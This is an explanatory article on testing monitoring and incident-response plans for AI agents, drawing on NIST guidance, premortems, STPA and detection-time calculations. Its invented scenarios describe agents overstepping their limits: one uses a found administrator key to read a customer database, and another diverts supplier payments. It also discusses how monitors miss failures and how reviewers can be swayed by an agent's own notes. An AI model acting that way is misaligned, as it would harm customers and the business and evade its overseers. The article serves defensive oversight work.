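# Stress-testing an AI system's monitoring plan against the failure its operators most fear

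## What a monitoring plan contains and what it means to test one

A monitoring plan is a document that sets out what a team observes about an AI system it runs, what raises an alert, who responds, how fast and with what authority. Teams write such plans for fraud filters, customer chatbots and AI agents. An agent takes a goal and acts on its own to reach it, by editing code, sending messages or moving money. Stress-testing a plan means choosing the failure the team fears most and asking who would notice if it began today, when they would notice, and whether they could still stop it.

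The last part of the question matters most. A team can take its time reversing some harms, for instance by restoring a deleted file from a backup. Other harms reach a point after which nobody can prevent or undo them, and an alarm that comes later can only help people investigate what happened.

A long and careful plan may still leave the question unanswered, because people naturally start with the tools they have, such as logs, dashboards and an on-call rota. The test starts with a described harm and works back to the first moment when anyone could have seen it coming. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, supports the case for such testing with its premise that AI incidents are inevitable, so detection is needed as well as prevention. Its criteria include whether people can observe what a system does and whether they can contain it.

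### One event, from signal to notification

In an invented case, a software company lets an AI agent repair bugs overnight. One repair needs data that the agent has no permission to read. The agent comes across an administrator's access key in an old configuration file, and at 02:10 it uses the key to open the customer database.

The login leaves *signals*, observable traces that exist whether or not anyone looks at them. The command appears in the agent's transcript, an unusual connection crosses the network, and the database registers an administrator's login. A signal lasts only if some system writes it to a *log* (a stored record) that the agent cannot alter afterwards. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the guidance calls for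 time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are sufficient to reconstruct what an agent did. How long the company keeps the logs matters too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, warns that the usual 90-day retention period can end before an outside victim hears of an incident.

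A *monitor* is any person, program or model that examines the system's behaviour and can raise an alert. Here it might be a fixed rule about administrator logins, or a second language model that reads the agent's transcript. The October guidance lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host machine and the network. TechRadar's contributor objects that the list leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, keys and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His firm sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the invented case partly supports his point because the database keeps its own login record, which provides evidence not written by the agent.

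That record is also easy to misread, because a login with a valid key looks like an administrator at work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern, raised at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss unauthorised actions by an agent. A plan needs both the transcript, which shows that the agent took a key nobody gave it, and the login record, which shows what the key opened.

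An *alert* is a signal from a monitor that has reached a person or an automatic response. A red line on a dashboard is not an alert until someone sees it. *Triage*, the next step, is the first judgment of whether the alert is real and how serious it is. For example, an on-call engineer who sees an administrator's login from the build server at 02:25 may well mistake it for a backup job.

The next step is the *decision* to stop the agent or let it run. If the engineer has to wake a manager first, the plan should include that call and the time it takes. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so the October guidance has operators shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. It also calls for a shutdown policy for when the monitors themselves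 fail or someone tampers with them, as The Vanguard USA reports. But Japan AISI points out that an operator who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary, and an engineer who has once halted a whole company's systems over a backup job will hesitate the next time.

*Containment* means ending the harm and keeping it from resuming. Killing the agent's process is not enough here, because any person or other agent with a copy of the key can still use it. The NIST workshop also noted that agents in general reach many tools and connected services, so isolating a single machine may not stop them. The company has to revoke the key and look for whatever the agent left behind, such as a new account or a scheduled job.

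*Notification* comes last in the written order, though the deadline for it may start running early. Under the October guidance, operators should inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and meet any legal reporting duties. In the invented case, the company must tell the customers whose records the agent read. It can identify them only if the database logged each query and the log still exists.

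### What the different tests can show

There are several kinds of test for a monitoring plan, and people often use their names loosely. The tests differ mainly in how much of the real system they involve.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Someone reads the plan against a checklist | An alert without an owner, a log that nobody keeps | Whether anything works as written |
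| Tabletop exercise | The people responsible talk through a scenario with a facilitator and touch no live system | Disagreement over who decides, information nobody would have, steps that take too long by the players' own estimates | Whether the monitors would really flag the failure |
| Red-team test | Skilled testers play the adversary against the real system | Whether the real defences catch that course of action | Courses the testers did not try |
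| Live drill | Staff carry out part of the response for real, such as revoking a key at night | How long the step takes and whether the tools work | Whether the alert that should start it would ever come |
| Incident review | The team reconstructs a failure that happened | Where the plan broke, on evidence | Failures that have not happened yet, or that nobody noticed |

Two red-team tests from 2026 suggest how much testing the real system can add to a test on paper. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes the tests, which CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran at operators of critical infrastructure that had asked for them. At one organisation, the testers broke into several workstations, raised their privileges across the domain and moved on to further systems, and the security operations centre never flagged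 them. The other organisation's centre caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers then had to start again from an assumed breach, as if they were already inside, and the centre still intercepted part of what they did. These were human testers on ordinary computer networks, so the results are weak evidence of how often monitors miss AI agents. They do illustrate a weakness of any test on paper. If staff at both organisations sincerely believed in their alarms, it would have been hard to tell the two apart by talking to them.

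A tabletop exercise lets a team study the failure it fears most without staging it on a live system or waiting for an incident review after it has happened. The October guidance allows AI systems to serve as red-teamers only where actions outside their scope "could not result in harm to critical systems". That limit doesn't apply to a discussion, so the team can follow the failure past the point where it could be reversed, into the hours when lawyers, customers and regulators are calling. The exercise takes several people an afternoon and produces a list of claims about the system, some of which turn out to be guesses. The team can then check those claims with *live tests*, which run a harmless imitation of the failure through the real monitors.

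The same AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop. A team reviewing an incident may therefore rerun the events without seeing the failure again. Replaying the recorded run against the monitors avoids part of this problem, and the October guidance suggests doing so before agents restart.

### Where the tabletop exercise comes from

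The method is much older than its use on AI. Emergency managers have long gathered fire chiefs, hospital directors and officials around a table to talk through a flood or an explosion before one occurs. The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, the federal government's common doctrine for exercises, separates discussion-based ones, such as tabletops, from operations-based ones, such as drills and full-scale exercises. NIST brought the format to computer systems in September 2006 with SP 800-84, a guide to test, training and exercise programmes for IT plans. It also distinguishes tabletops, in which staff discuss their roles and responses, from functional exercises, in which they carry out their duties in a simulated operational setting.

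*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on responding to computer incidents back to 1991. Early editions of NIST's main guide helped organisations set up incident-response teams, which were then a new function. The 2025 revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), treats response as an integral part of managing cybersecurity risk.

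Tabletop exercises first treated AI as something to defend. In June 2024 CISA and its partners held the first US federal tabletop exercise devoted to AI, on a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system. A second followed that year, and Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, reports that about 150 government and industry specialists contributed to the resulting playbook on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Other organisers have used scenarios without an attacker. Slides by In-Q-Tel (IQT, 2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, describe one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that analysts are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The 2026 NIST workshop, which had more than 400 participants, covered tabletop exercises about failures of AI agents,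 where the AI system itself does the damage.

### What official texts ask for

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in regulated products. A provider must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the risks, collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use those data to assess whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation.

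In practice, the duty begins when the rules for high-risk systems do, and EU legislators have postponed those rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 72 sets no deadline for the plan to catch a failure and does not require an exercise, so a provider could comply in good faith without knowing whether anyone would be awake at 02:25.

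On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that "SI" covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. Readers will misunderstand a federal document from late 2026 if they assume the term has its usual meaning in philosophy and AI research, where "superintelligence" usually refers to a system far more capable than any human.

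The October guidance is the most specific of these texts on agents. In it, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but add that they "may also apply to deployers", the businesses that run finished agents. For most companies that run an agent, the guidance is therefore a model to borrow from. The National Law Review's contributors still expect it to become a standard of reasonable conduct and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

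The guidance's central term is "SI control incident", shortened here to *control incident*. This occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine the policies, controls or security measures an operator has explicitly or implicitly set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The National Law Review's summary describes a *near-miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. It also notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm need not involve hacking. The guidance's examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the misuse of physical machinery.

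"Uninstructed" limits the term to cases where neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides a command in a document and the agent obeys it (prompt injection), the guidance counts the action as instructed. It treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. TechRadar's contributor calls this a blind spot, since the victim's loss is the same whether or not the action was instructed. The agencies' distinction suits their purpose of learning when agents depart from their mandate unprompted, and a prompt injection attack may still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident with its own reporting duties.

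The distinction is much less useful for a monitoring plan. At 02:25 the engineer on call cannot tell whether the agent took the administrator's key on its own initiative or because it followed an instruction planted in a code comment, and the key needs revoking either way. A team can therefore use the official definition in its reports and still choose a feared failure that falls outside it.

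## Choosing the failure to test against

A tabletop exercise follows one failure from its first signal to its consequences, so the team has to choose that failure in advance. If the team picks one that its monitors already catch, the exercise will only confirm what it already knew. Before any discussion, each person lists candidates alone. The team then merges the lists, ranks the candidates and picks one, the *feared failure*. Finally, it writes a short statement of who or what acts, what they act on, what harm results, and where the *point of no return* lies, after which the harm can't be undone.

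An invented wholesaler, whose figures are all illustrative, uses an AI agent to send 2,000 payments a day to suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares each with the purchase order and the delivery note, and instructs the bank to pay. It also keeps the supplier register and amends an entry when a supplier writes to say it has moved or changed banks. The participants will be the head of finance, a clerk who answers suppliers' complaints, the engineer who set up the agent and someone from IT security. They will probably fear different failures, and the clerk may know something about the agent that the engineer doesn't.

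The clerk may also keep it to herself. McDermott (2023) recalls a class at a 2022 conference where the psychologist Gary Klein gave participants time to review the agenda, then asked for questions or comments on the plan. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but said nothing, and neither did anyone else. The silence turned out to be part of the lesson. Speaking up takes more courage at the wholesaler, because a remark about the agent also reflects on the colleague who built it. Once the head of finance has named hackers as the main worry, the others are also likely to name them. Private lists avoid both problems and take about ten minutes.

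### Imagining that the failure has happened

Klein's class was about the *premortem*, his technique for having people privately list reasons for failure during a meeting. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how it works. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out for fear of being impolitic. Each person in turn then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. In one of Klein's cases, a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting wrote that the software would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. It emerged that the developers had already built a shortcut but had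 been reluctant to mention it.

The announcement needs different wording for a monitoring plan. The leader at the wholesaler might say that it is next March and the payment agent has done serious damage that nobody noticed until it was too late. Each person writes down what the agent did.

The evidence for the technique is thinner than its popularity suggests. Its best-known figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that people who imagine a future event has already happened become 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it. Collins's *The premortem* reports instead that people who imagined an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, and that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. On this account, "correctly"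 is Klein's addition, and the longer list could contain the same good ideas with more padding. This matters less for the first step of choosing a failure, because the team will discard most of the list anyway and can only choose from what someone wrote down. But the 1989 result gives no reason to believe that the candidates on the list are the right ones.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) measured how a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, changes their confidence in it. By Collins's account, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower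 confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked. The recovery suggests that a team testing a monitoring plan may imagine a failure, think of a fix and feel reassured without checking whether the fix works.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also summarises, is more relevant here because it did assess quality. Teams of four to six experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, potentially catastrophic risks that the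 people behind the real project had missed. This is decent evidence, though it comes from a single scenario. Practitioners' experience also supports the technique. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommended it after reviewing 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, though it was judging a practice that its own members used.

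*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a series of studies in which the technique reduced overconfidence but also led participants to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. At the wholesaler, this would mean several lists about hackers and bank outages, and none about the rule on approving new bank details that the head of finance relaxed last spring to save time. The leader can counter this by asking everyone for at least one failure that starts with a decision of their own.

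*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) found that ten teams of game developers came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure, too many for a team to run an exercise on each. Candidates from different lists can be merged if the agent does the same thing and the harm is the same, even when the causes differ. "Someone sends the agent a forged letter about a new bank account" and "the agent copies an account number from the wrong document" count as one failure, since either way the money goes to a stranger. A list of categories helps to show what everyone has overlooked. The US company Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents, starts each project by writing a "harm taxonomy" of around 15 categories, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. It covers both obvious harms, such as violence, and risks particular to the client's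 business. With a similar list, the wholesaler's team might notice that nobody had thought of payments that break the law. Published incidents are another source of candidates.

### Working through the controls

A premortem identifies only the failures that its participants can imagine. *Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry, relies less on imagination and more on a fixed set of questions. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when someone or something fails to keep a process within safe limits, which can occur even when no part has broken.

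*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA's four steps to an imagined AI company. The company lets an agent run research experiments with access to confidential code, and nobody knows whether the agent can be trusted.

In the first step, the analyst draws the system's boundary and lists *losses*, which are outcomes the people concerned would find unacceptable, and *hazards*, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Mylius lists six losses for the company and focuses on the loss of intellectual property. The matching hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, which here is that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

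The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Arrows in one direction show commands, or *control actions*, and arrows in the other show the feedback that controllers rely on. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or another AI model. In Mylius's diagram, the team that maintains the safeguards is responsible for one of the control actions, shutting down the whole deployment.

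Next, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The controller may not take it; take it when it does harm; take it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For the shutdown, one unsafe case is that the team delays it after the agent has tried to send out data.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. STPA calls such an explanation a *loss scenario*. In Mylius's scenario for the delayed shutdown, the team detects the attempt but lets the agent continue under closer watch, because an important research task is unfinished, managers are pressing for results and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The company loses its code even though the monitor worked. People who start by asking what the AI might do wrong could easily miss this kind of failure.

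Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They too highlight a late stop, in which the oversight team shuts down an instance of the agent after it has already produced harmful output. They give two typical causes: the team sees the need to act but the company's decision procedure takes too long, or the signal exists but sits in a queue or gets lost on the way. Neither study shows how often this happens, since both analyse a model of a company on paper. Their agreement is also not fully independent, because Mylius commented on the later paper and both papers present examples that their authors selected. Still, the late stop belongs on almost any list of candidates.

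Carlucci and colleagues also used a related technique, the functional resonance analysis method, to look for harm that arises while every control works as designed. In one pattern they describe, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and ends up confirming what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent might change a supplier's account number and add a note that the supplier confirmed the change by email, and the clerk might read the note and approve the change.

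A full STPA is probably more than a wholesaler needs, although the method can be useful on a small scale. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that could have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. He also recommends that a team concentrate on the hazards that worry it most, if it already knows which those are, and suggests that loss scenarios could provide material for tabletop exercises. The wholesaler could take a single control action, the hold that finance staff can place on a payment, and go through the four ways it could be unsafe. Staff could fail to hold a payment to a stranger's account, hold an honest supplier's payments so that the supplier stops delivering, place the hold after the bank has paid, or lift it after correcting one account but before checking which others the agent changed. The last is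 a good candidate for the test, and a premortem might well have missed it.

STPA does not determine which candidate the team should choose. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because estimating severity and likelihood requires operational data that isn't public, and estimates made without it would look more reliable than they are. They add that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. A company that runs its own agent has at least some of the missing data, so the ranking falls to its own staff.

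### Scoring the candidates

Engineers have a standard tool for ranking, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). They list the ways in which each part of a product or process can fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (*S*) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence (*O*) is how often they expect the failure. Difficulty of detection (*D*) is how likely the existing checks are to miss it, so that a 10 stands for a failure that would almost certainly get through. The score, or *risk priority number*, is the product:

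score = *S* × *O* × *D*

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and engineers deal with the highest scores first. The wholesaler's team might rate its candidates as follows (the ratings are illustrative).

| What the agent does | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same invoice twice | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Pays genuine invoices to falsified bank details | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
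| Pays a company under sanctions | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Gets stuck in a loop and runs up computing costs | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |
| Stops overnight, so that suppliers get paid late | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

The score ranks duplicate payments first. They happen about once a week, when a supplier resends an invoice under a new number and the agent treats it as new. But the supplier is an honest business that the wholesaler deals with every month, and it will normally credit the overpayment against the next delivery. Money sent to falsified bank details is probably gone, and the wholesaler still owes the supplier. Hardly anyone in the finance department would call the duplicates the worse failure.

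One reason is that multiplying the ratings lets a high one make up for a low one, although they are only ranks. An 8 for occurrence doesn't mean that something happens 8/3 times as often as a 3. Suppose a duplicate costs 100 euros in staff time and happens weekly, while a diversion of payments costs 500,000 euros and happens once in five years. Over those five years, the duplicates cost about 26,000 euros, roughly a nineteenth of the cost of the diversion. The ranking is also fragile. It reverses if the team rates the occurrence of falsified details at 4 instead of 3, which raises the score from 243 to 324, and the team has no good basis for choosing between those ratings because this has never happened to the company.

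The detection rating causes another problem when the purpose is to test a monitoring plan. Engineers in a factory can measure how often an inspection catches a cracked part, but the wholesaler's rating for falsified bank details is an opinion about the monitors being tested. If the engineer is sure his rule would flag any changed account number, he may rate the difficulty of detection at 2. The score then falls to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54, the same as for an agent stuck in a loop, and the failure drops out of consideration because of a belief that nobody has tested.

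FMEA also suits some failures better than others. Carlucci and colleagues did not use it in their study because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to harm that comes from how components interact. Falsified bank details can cause this kind of harm. If the details came in a forged letter, no component failed, because the agent read the letter correctly and updated the register as it should, and the bank paid as instructed.

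The ratings are still worth collecting if each person writes theirs down before hearing anyone else's. If the engineer rates the difficulty of detection at 2 and the clerk rates it at 9, one of them knows something the other does not, or one of them is wrong. That disagreement is more useful for choosing a scenario than the average of the two numbers.

### Whether fear is a good guide

A sceptic could object to testing what people fear, because fear follows what is vivid and recent. A finance department that has spent the summer reading about AI agents escaping test environments will fear that, whatever its own agent is likely to do. People are also bad at allowing for causes of failure they haven't been shown. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which researchers took a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, and removed six of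 the twelve causes in one branch. They then asked hospitality managers for probabilities. The managers should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they added very little of it. The premortem may worsen the problem, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain an imagined event come to think it more likely.

The objection is sound about likelihood, so nobody should read the wholesaler's choice of falsified bank details as a forecast. The objection is weaker against choosing that scenario for an exercise, because an exercise tests whether the plan would cope, and a rare failure can be well worth testing if it could ruin the company. The fault-tree study also counts against relying on systematic lists alone. The managers mistook a neat diagram for a nearly complete one, and a team with a finished STPA could make the same mistake.

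Others would advise the team to exercise the most plausible serious failure instead. Players take a familiar scenario seriously, whereas they may dismiss an exotic one as impossible, and they get to practise steps they will soon need. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security told IT Brew that a rogue agent is, more often than not, stuck in a loop that uses up tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, rather than mounting a grand cyberattack. JetStream sells a tool for isolating and restarting such agents, but the remark is believable. But a looping agent shows up on the next bill, and the people who deal with it every month already know how to stop it, so they would learn little more from an exercise.

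The two pieces of advice differ much less once the team sets a *severity floor*, a minimum rating below which it drops a candidate however often the failure occurs. The team should agree on the floor before anyone sees a score, or people will move it to save their favourite. With a floor of 8, the wholesaler keeps two of its five candidates, the falsified bank details and the payment to a company under sanctions. The falsified bank details are also quite plausible, as fraudsters were sending human clerks forged letters about new bank accounts long before companies used AI agents.

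Among the candidates above the floor, the team should prefer the failure it is least sure of detecting, because testing that one will teach it the most. Confidence in detection is a poor reason to pass over a failure. IT Brew reports a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident of finding a rogue agent, while 26% believed they could gauge its impact within minutes. WanAware has an interest in such results, but many of the respondents seem to have been sure of finding the agent without being sure of quickly finding out what it had done. At the wholesaler, the bank checks every payment against a sanctions list and the staff have seen it block one, but nobody has ever seen a monitor catch a changed account number. The team therefore chooses the falsified bank details.

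The team can guard against vividness by running a second scenario later, chosen by a different method. The falsified details came from the premortem, so the second scenario could come from the STPA questions about the payment hold. For example, the clerk might see the alert in time, but the head of finance might refuse to hold the payments because the company would lose its early-payment discount. This takes another afternoon. If the team can spare only one, testing the feared failure seems the better use of it, except perhaps for people who have never done an exercise and would learn more from a simpler case.

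### Writing the failure down

"The agent goes wrong" is what people tend to say when asked what worries them, and no one can test a plan against it. It gives no hint of which log would hold a trace, or when a warning would come too late. "The agent commits payment fraud" sounds more precise but has much the same defect, and it adds a question of intent that the staff on duty couldn't settle. The wholesaler's team writes instead:

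The payment agent replaces existing suppliers' bank details in the register with those of accounts the suppliers do not control, and pays genuine invoices into those accounts. The wholesaler loses the money and still owes the suppliers. The loss becomes final when the account holder moves the money on, because the bank can no longer recall it.

Each part of the statement gives the team something to check. Because the agent acts on the register, the first trace should be a changed entry there, before any money has moved. The team can tell from the harm whom to involve, since suppliers will want to know when they will be paid. The point of no return is the easiest part to get wrong. The money may have been gone for weeks by the time a supplier complains and the company feels the damage. A team that sets the point too late will conclude that its plan works when it doesn't. If the staff are unsure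 how long a recall remains possible, they should ask the bank, and use the earlier of two possible moments until they have an answer.

The statement leaves out why the agent changes the details. A forged letter, a misread document and an agent acting on its own initiative all lead to the same wrong entry in the register, and whoever plays the adversary in the exercise can choose between them. The team also leaves out phrases such as "without anyone noticing", because the exercise is meant to test whether anyone would notice, and every plan would fail against a failure defined as unnoticed. The team can check the wording by showing it to a colleague who wasn't at the meeting, describing a few payments and asking which of them would count. If she hesitates over a supplier who really has changed banks, the words "accounts that the suppliers do not control" should settle it.

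## Calculating whether an alarm would come in time

The wholesaler's team has named the first trace of its feared failure, a changed entry in the supplier register, and the point of no return, when the bank can no longer recall the money. The time between the two is the *time budget*. The plan can prevent the harm only if four steps fit into it:

time to alert + time to read the alert + time to decide + time to contain < time budget

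Security specialists have long used versions of this inequality. In *Time-based security explained*, Schwartau (1998) proposed *P* > *D* + *R* for computer systems, where *P* is how long a protective device holds out, *D* is the time to detect an attack and *R* is the time to react. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. The alarm goes off about a second after the break-in and the police take two minutes to arrive, so robbers who leave within 120 seconds get away, and a faster alarm would save at most about a second.

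Guards at nuclear sites use the same idea, which Sandia National Laboratories' course text *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) calls the principle of timely detection. On an intruder's route, the *critical detection point* is the last sensor at which the guards still need less time to respond than the intruder needs to finish. Only the chance of detecting him by that point counts towards the chance of stopping him. Training slides by Oak Ridge National Laboratory show how to find the point by counting backwards from the end of the theft. In their example, the thief's last steps are to reach the outer fence, which takes 30 seconds, and to climb it, which takes 10. An alarm when he starts towards the fence would come too late, because it leaves 40 seconds and the guards need 100.

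A team can count backwards for an AI agent too. It starts at the point of no return and subtracts the time needed to contain the agent, decide on a response and read the alert. The result is the latest moment at which an alert can still prevent the harm. Just as Sandia rates a whole site by its weakest route, the team should do this calculation for the fastest course the failure could take.

### Estimating the four times

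The *time to alert* runs from the first trace to the moment the alert reaches someone's screen or inbox. If the monitor has caught real problems before, the team can measure this time by comparing each event's timestamp in the source system with that of the alert. Otherwise, the monitor's schedule gives an upper limit, so a nightly check can take up to a day to catch an event. Some of the timestamps may not exist. The non-profit Partnership on AI reports that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that businesses need for monitoring. Where a record is missing, the team should enter the longest time it can't rule out.

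The ticket system usually shows when an alert arrived and when a person first acted on it, which can be used to estimate the *time to read*. The rota shows who is on duty, but not who is checking alerts. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a hijacking in February 2014 that was detected quickly because the Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot himself told ground control he had taken over the plane. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning, and the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8:00.

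Few systems record the *time to decide*, but the team can estimate it from old chat messages and emails by finding the first "is this real?" and the eventual "stop it". It also helps to count the people who have a say. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains a sample table of responsibilities for taking a model offline. The incident commander is accountable, an engineer carries out the step, legal and compliance staff advise, and communications staff are informed. At 02:25, someone would have to wake a lawyer to get that advice. The framework also says organisations should define decision thresholds in advance, which can remove most of the delay. If the wholesaler has already agreed that three changed accounts in a day justify a freeze, nobody has to debate it at night.

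For the payment agent, the *time to contain* depends on the bank, so the team has to ask the bank how long a freeze takes and whether it takes longer at weekends.

The team should use slow cases for all four terms. Suppose a clerk reads nine alerts one hour after each arrives, and a tenth, which arrived on a Friday evening, after 63 hours. The average is 7.2 hours. If eight hours are available for reading, the average passes the test, but one alert in ten fails it. Real data can be just as lopsided. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 1,795 publicly reported cases of hacking and malicious software, 150 of which gave an exact time to discovery. The mean was 198 days, but victims discovered about 72% of the attacks sooner than that, and the slowest discovery took six years. These figures are old and concern human attackers, so the team should not use them for an AI agent. They also leave out every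 attack that the victim never discovered.

The four terms tend to be slow together. On a public holiday, the clerk doesn't see her alerts, the head of finance is away from his phone, and the bank doesn't act. Even so, adding up the slowest value of each term could be too strict, because few incidents will meet all four at once. A reasonable compromise is to choose one specific bad moment, such as the Saturday before a public holiday, and estimate all four terms for that moment.

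A team with plenty of records can do better. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method, simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator, for calculating the probability that guards respond in time. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the full method lets delay and response times vary around a mean, whereas a simplified classroom version uses one fixed response time from the site's plans. That fixed time is only as reliable as the plan, which the team is still testing.

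### The chance that a monitor catches the failure

The inequality assumes that an alert comes at all. A monitor flags an event only if it examines the event and then recognises it as a failure. The chance of both is

*p* = coverage × sensitivity

where *coverage* is the share of activity that the monitor examines and *sensitivity* is the share of true failures it flags among those it examines. It misses a single failure with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* failures and each is caught or missed independently of the others, it misses them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

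1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the wholesaler example, whose figures are all illustrative, the agent diverts five of its 2,000 payments a day, and the bank can recall each payment for three days. The agent pays the first diverted invoice within minutes of changing the register, so the time budget is also about three days. A reviewer checks a random 2% of payments, or 40 a day, and recognises 90% of the diverted ones she sees, so her chance of catching any given diverted payment is *p* = 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.982⁵ = 8.7% in a day and 1 − 0.982¹⁵ = 24% in three days. On average, she would need about eleven days to find the first one.

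Training the reviewer would hardly help. Even if she recognised every diverted payment she saw, her chance of catching one within three days would rise only from 24% to 26%, because she never sees 98% of the payments. To raise that chance to 95%, the wholesaler would need to sample about 20% of payments, or 400 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because a flag on the third day leaves no time to act. If reading, deciding and freezing together take one day, only the ten payments diverted in the first two days count. The chance of a flag in time falls from 24% to 17%, and reaching 95% takes about 575 reviews a day. So *n* should count only the failures before the critical detection point.

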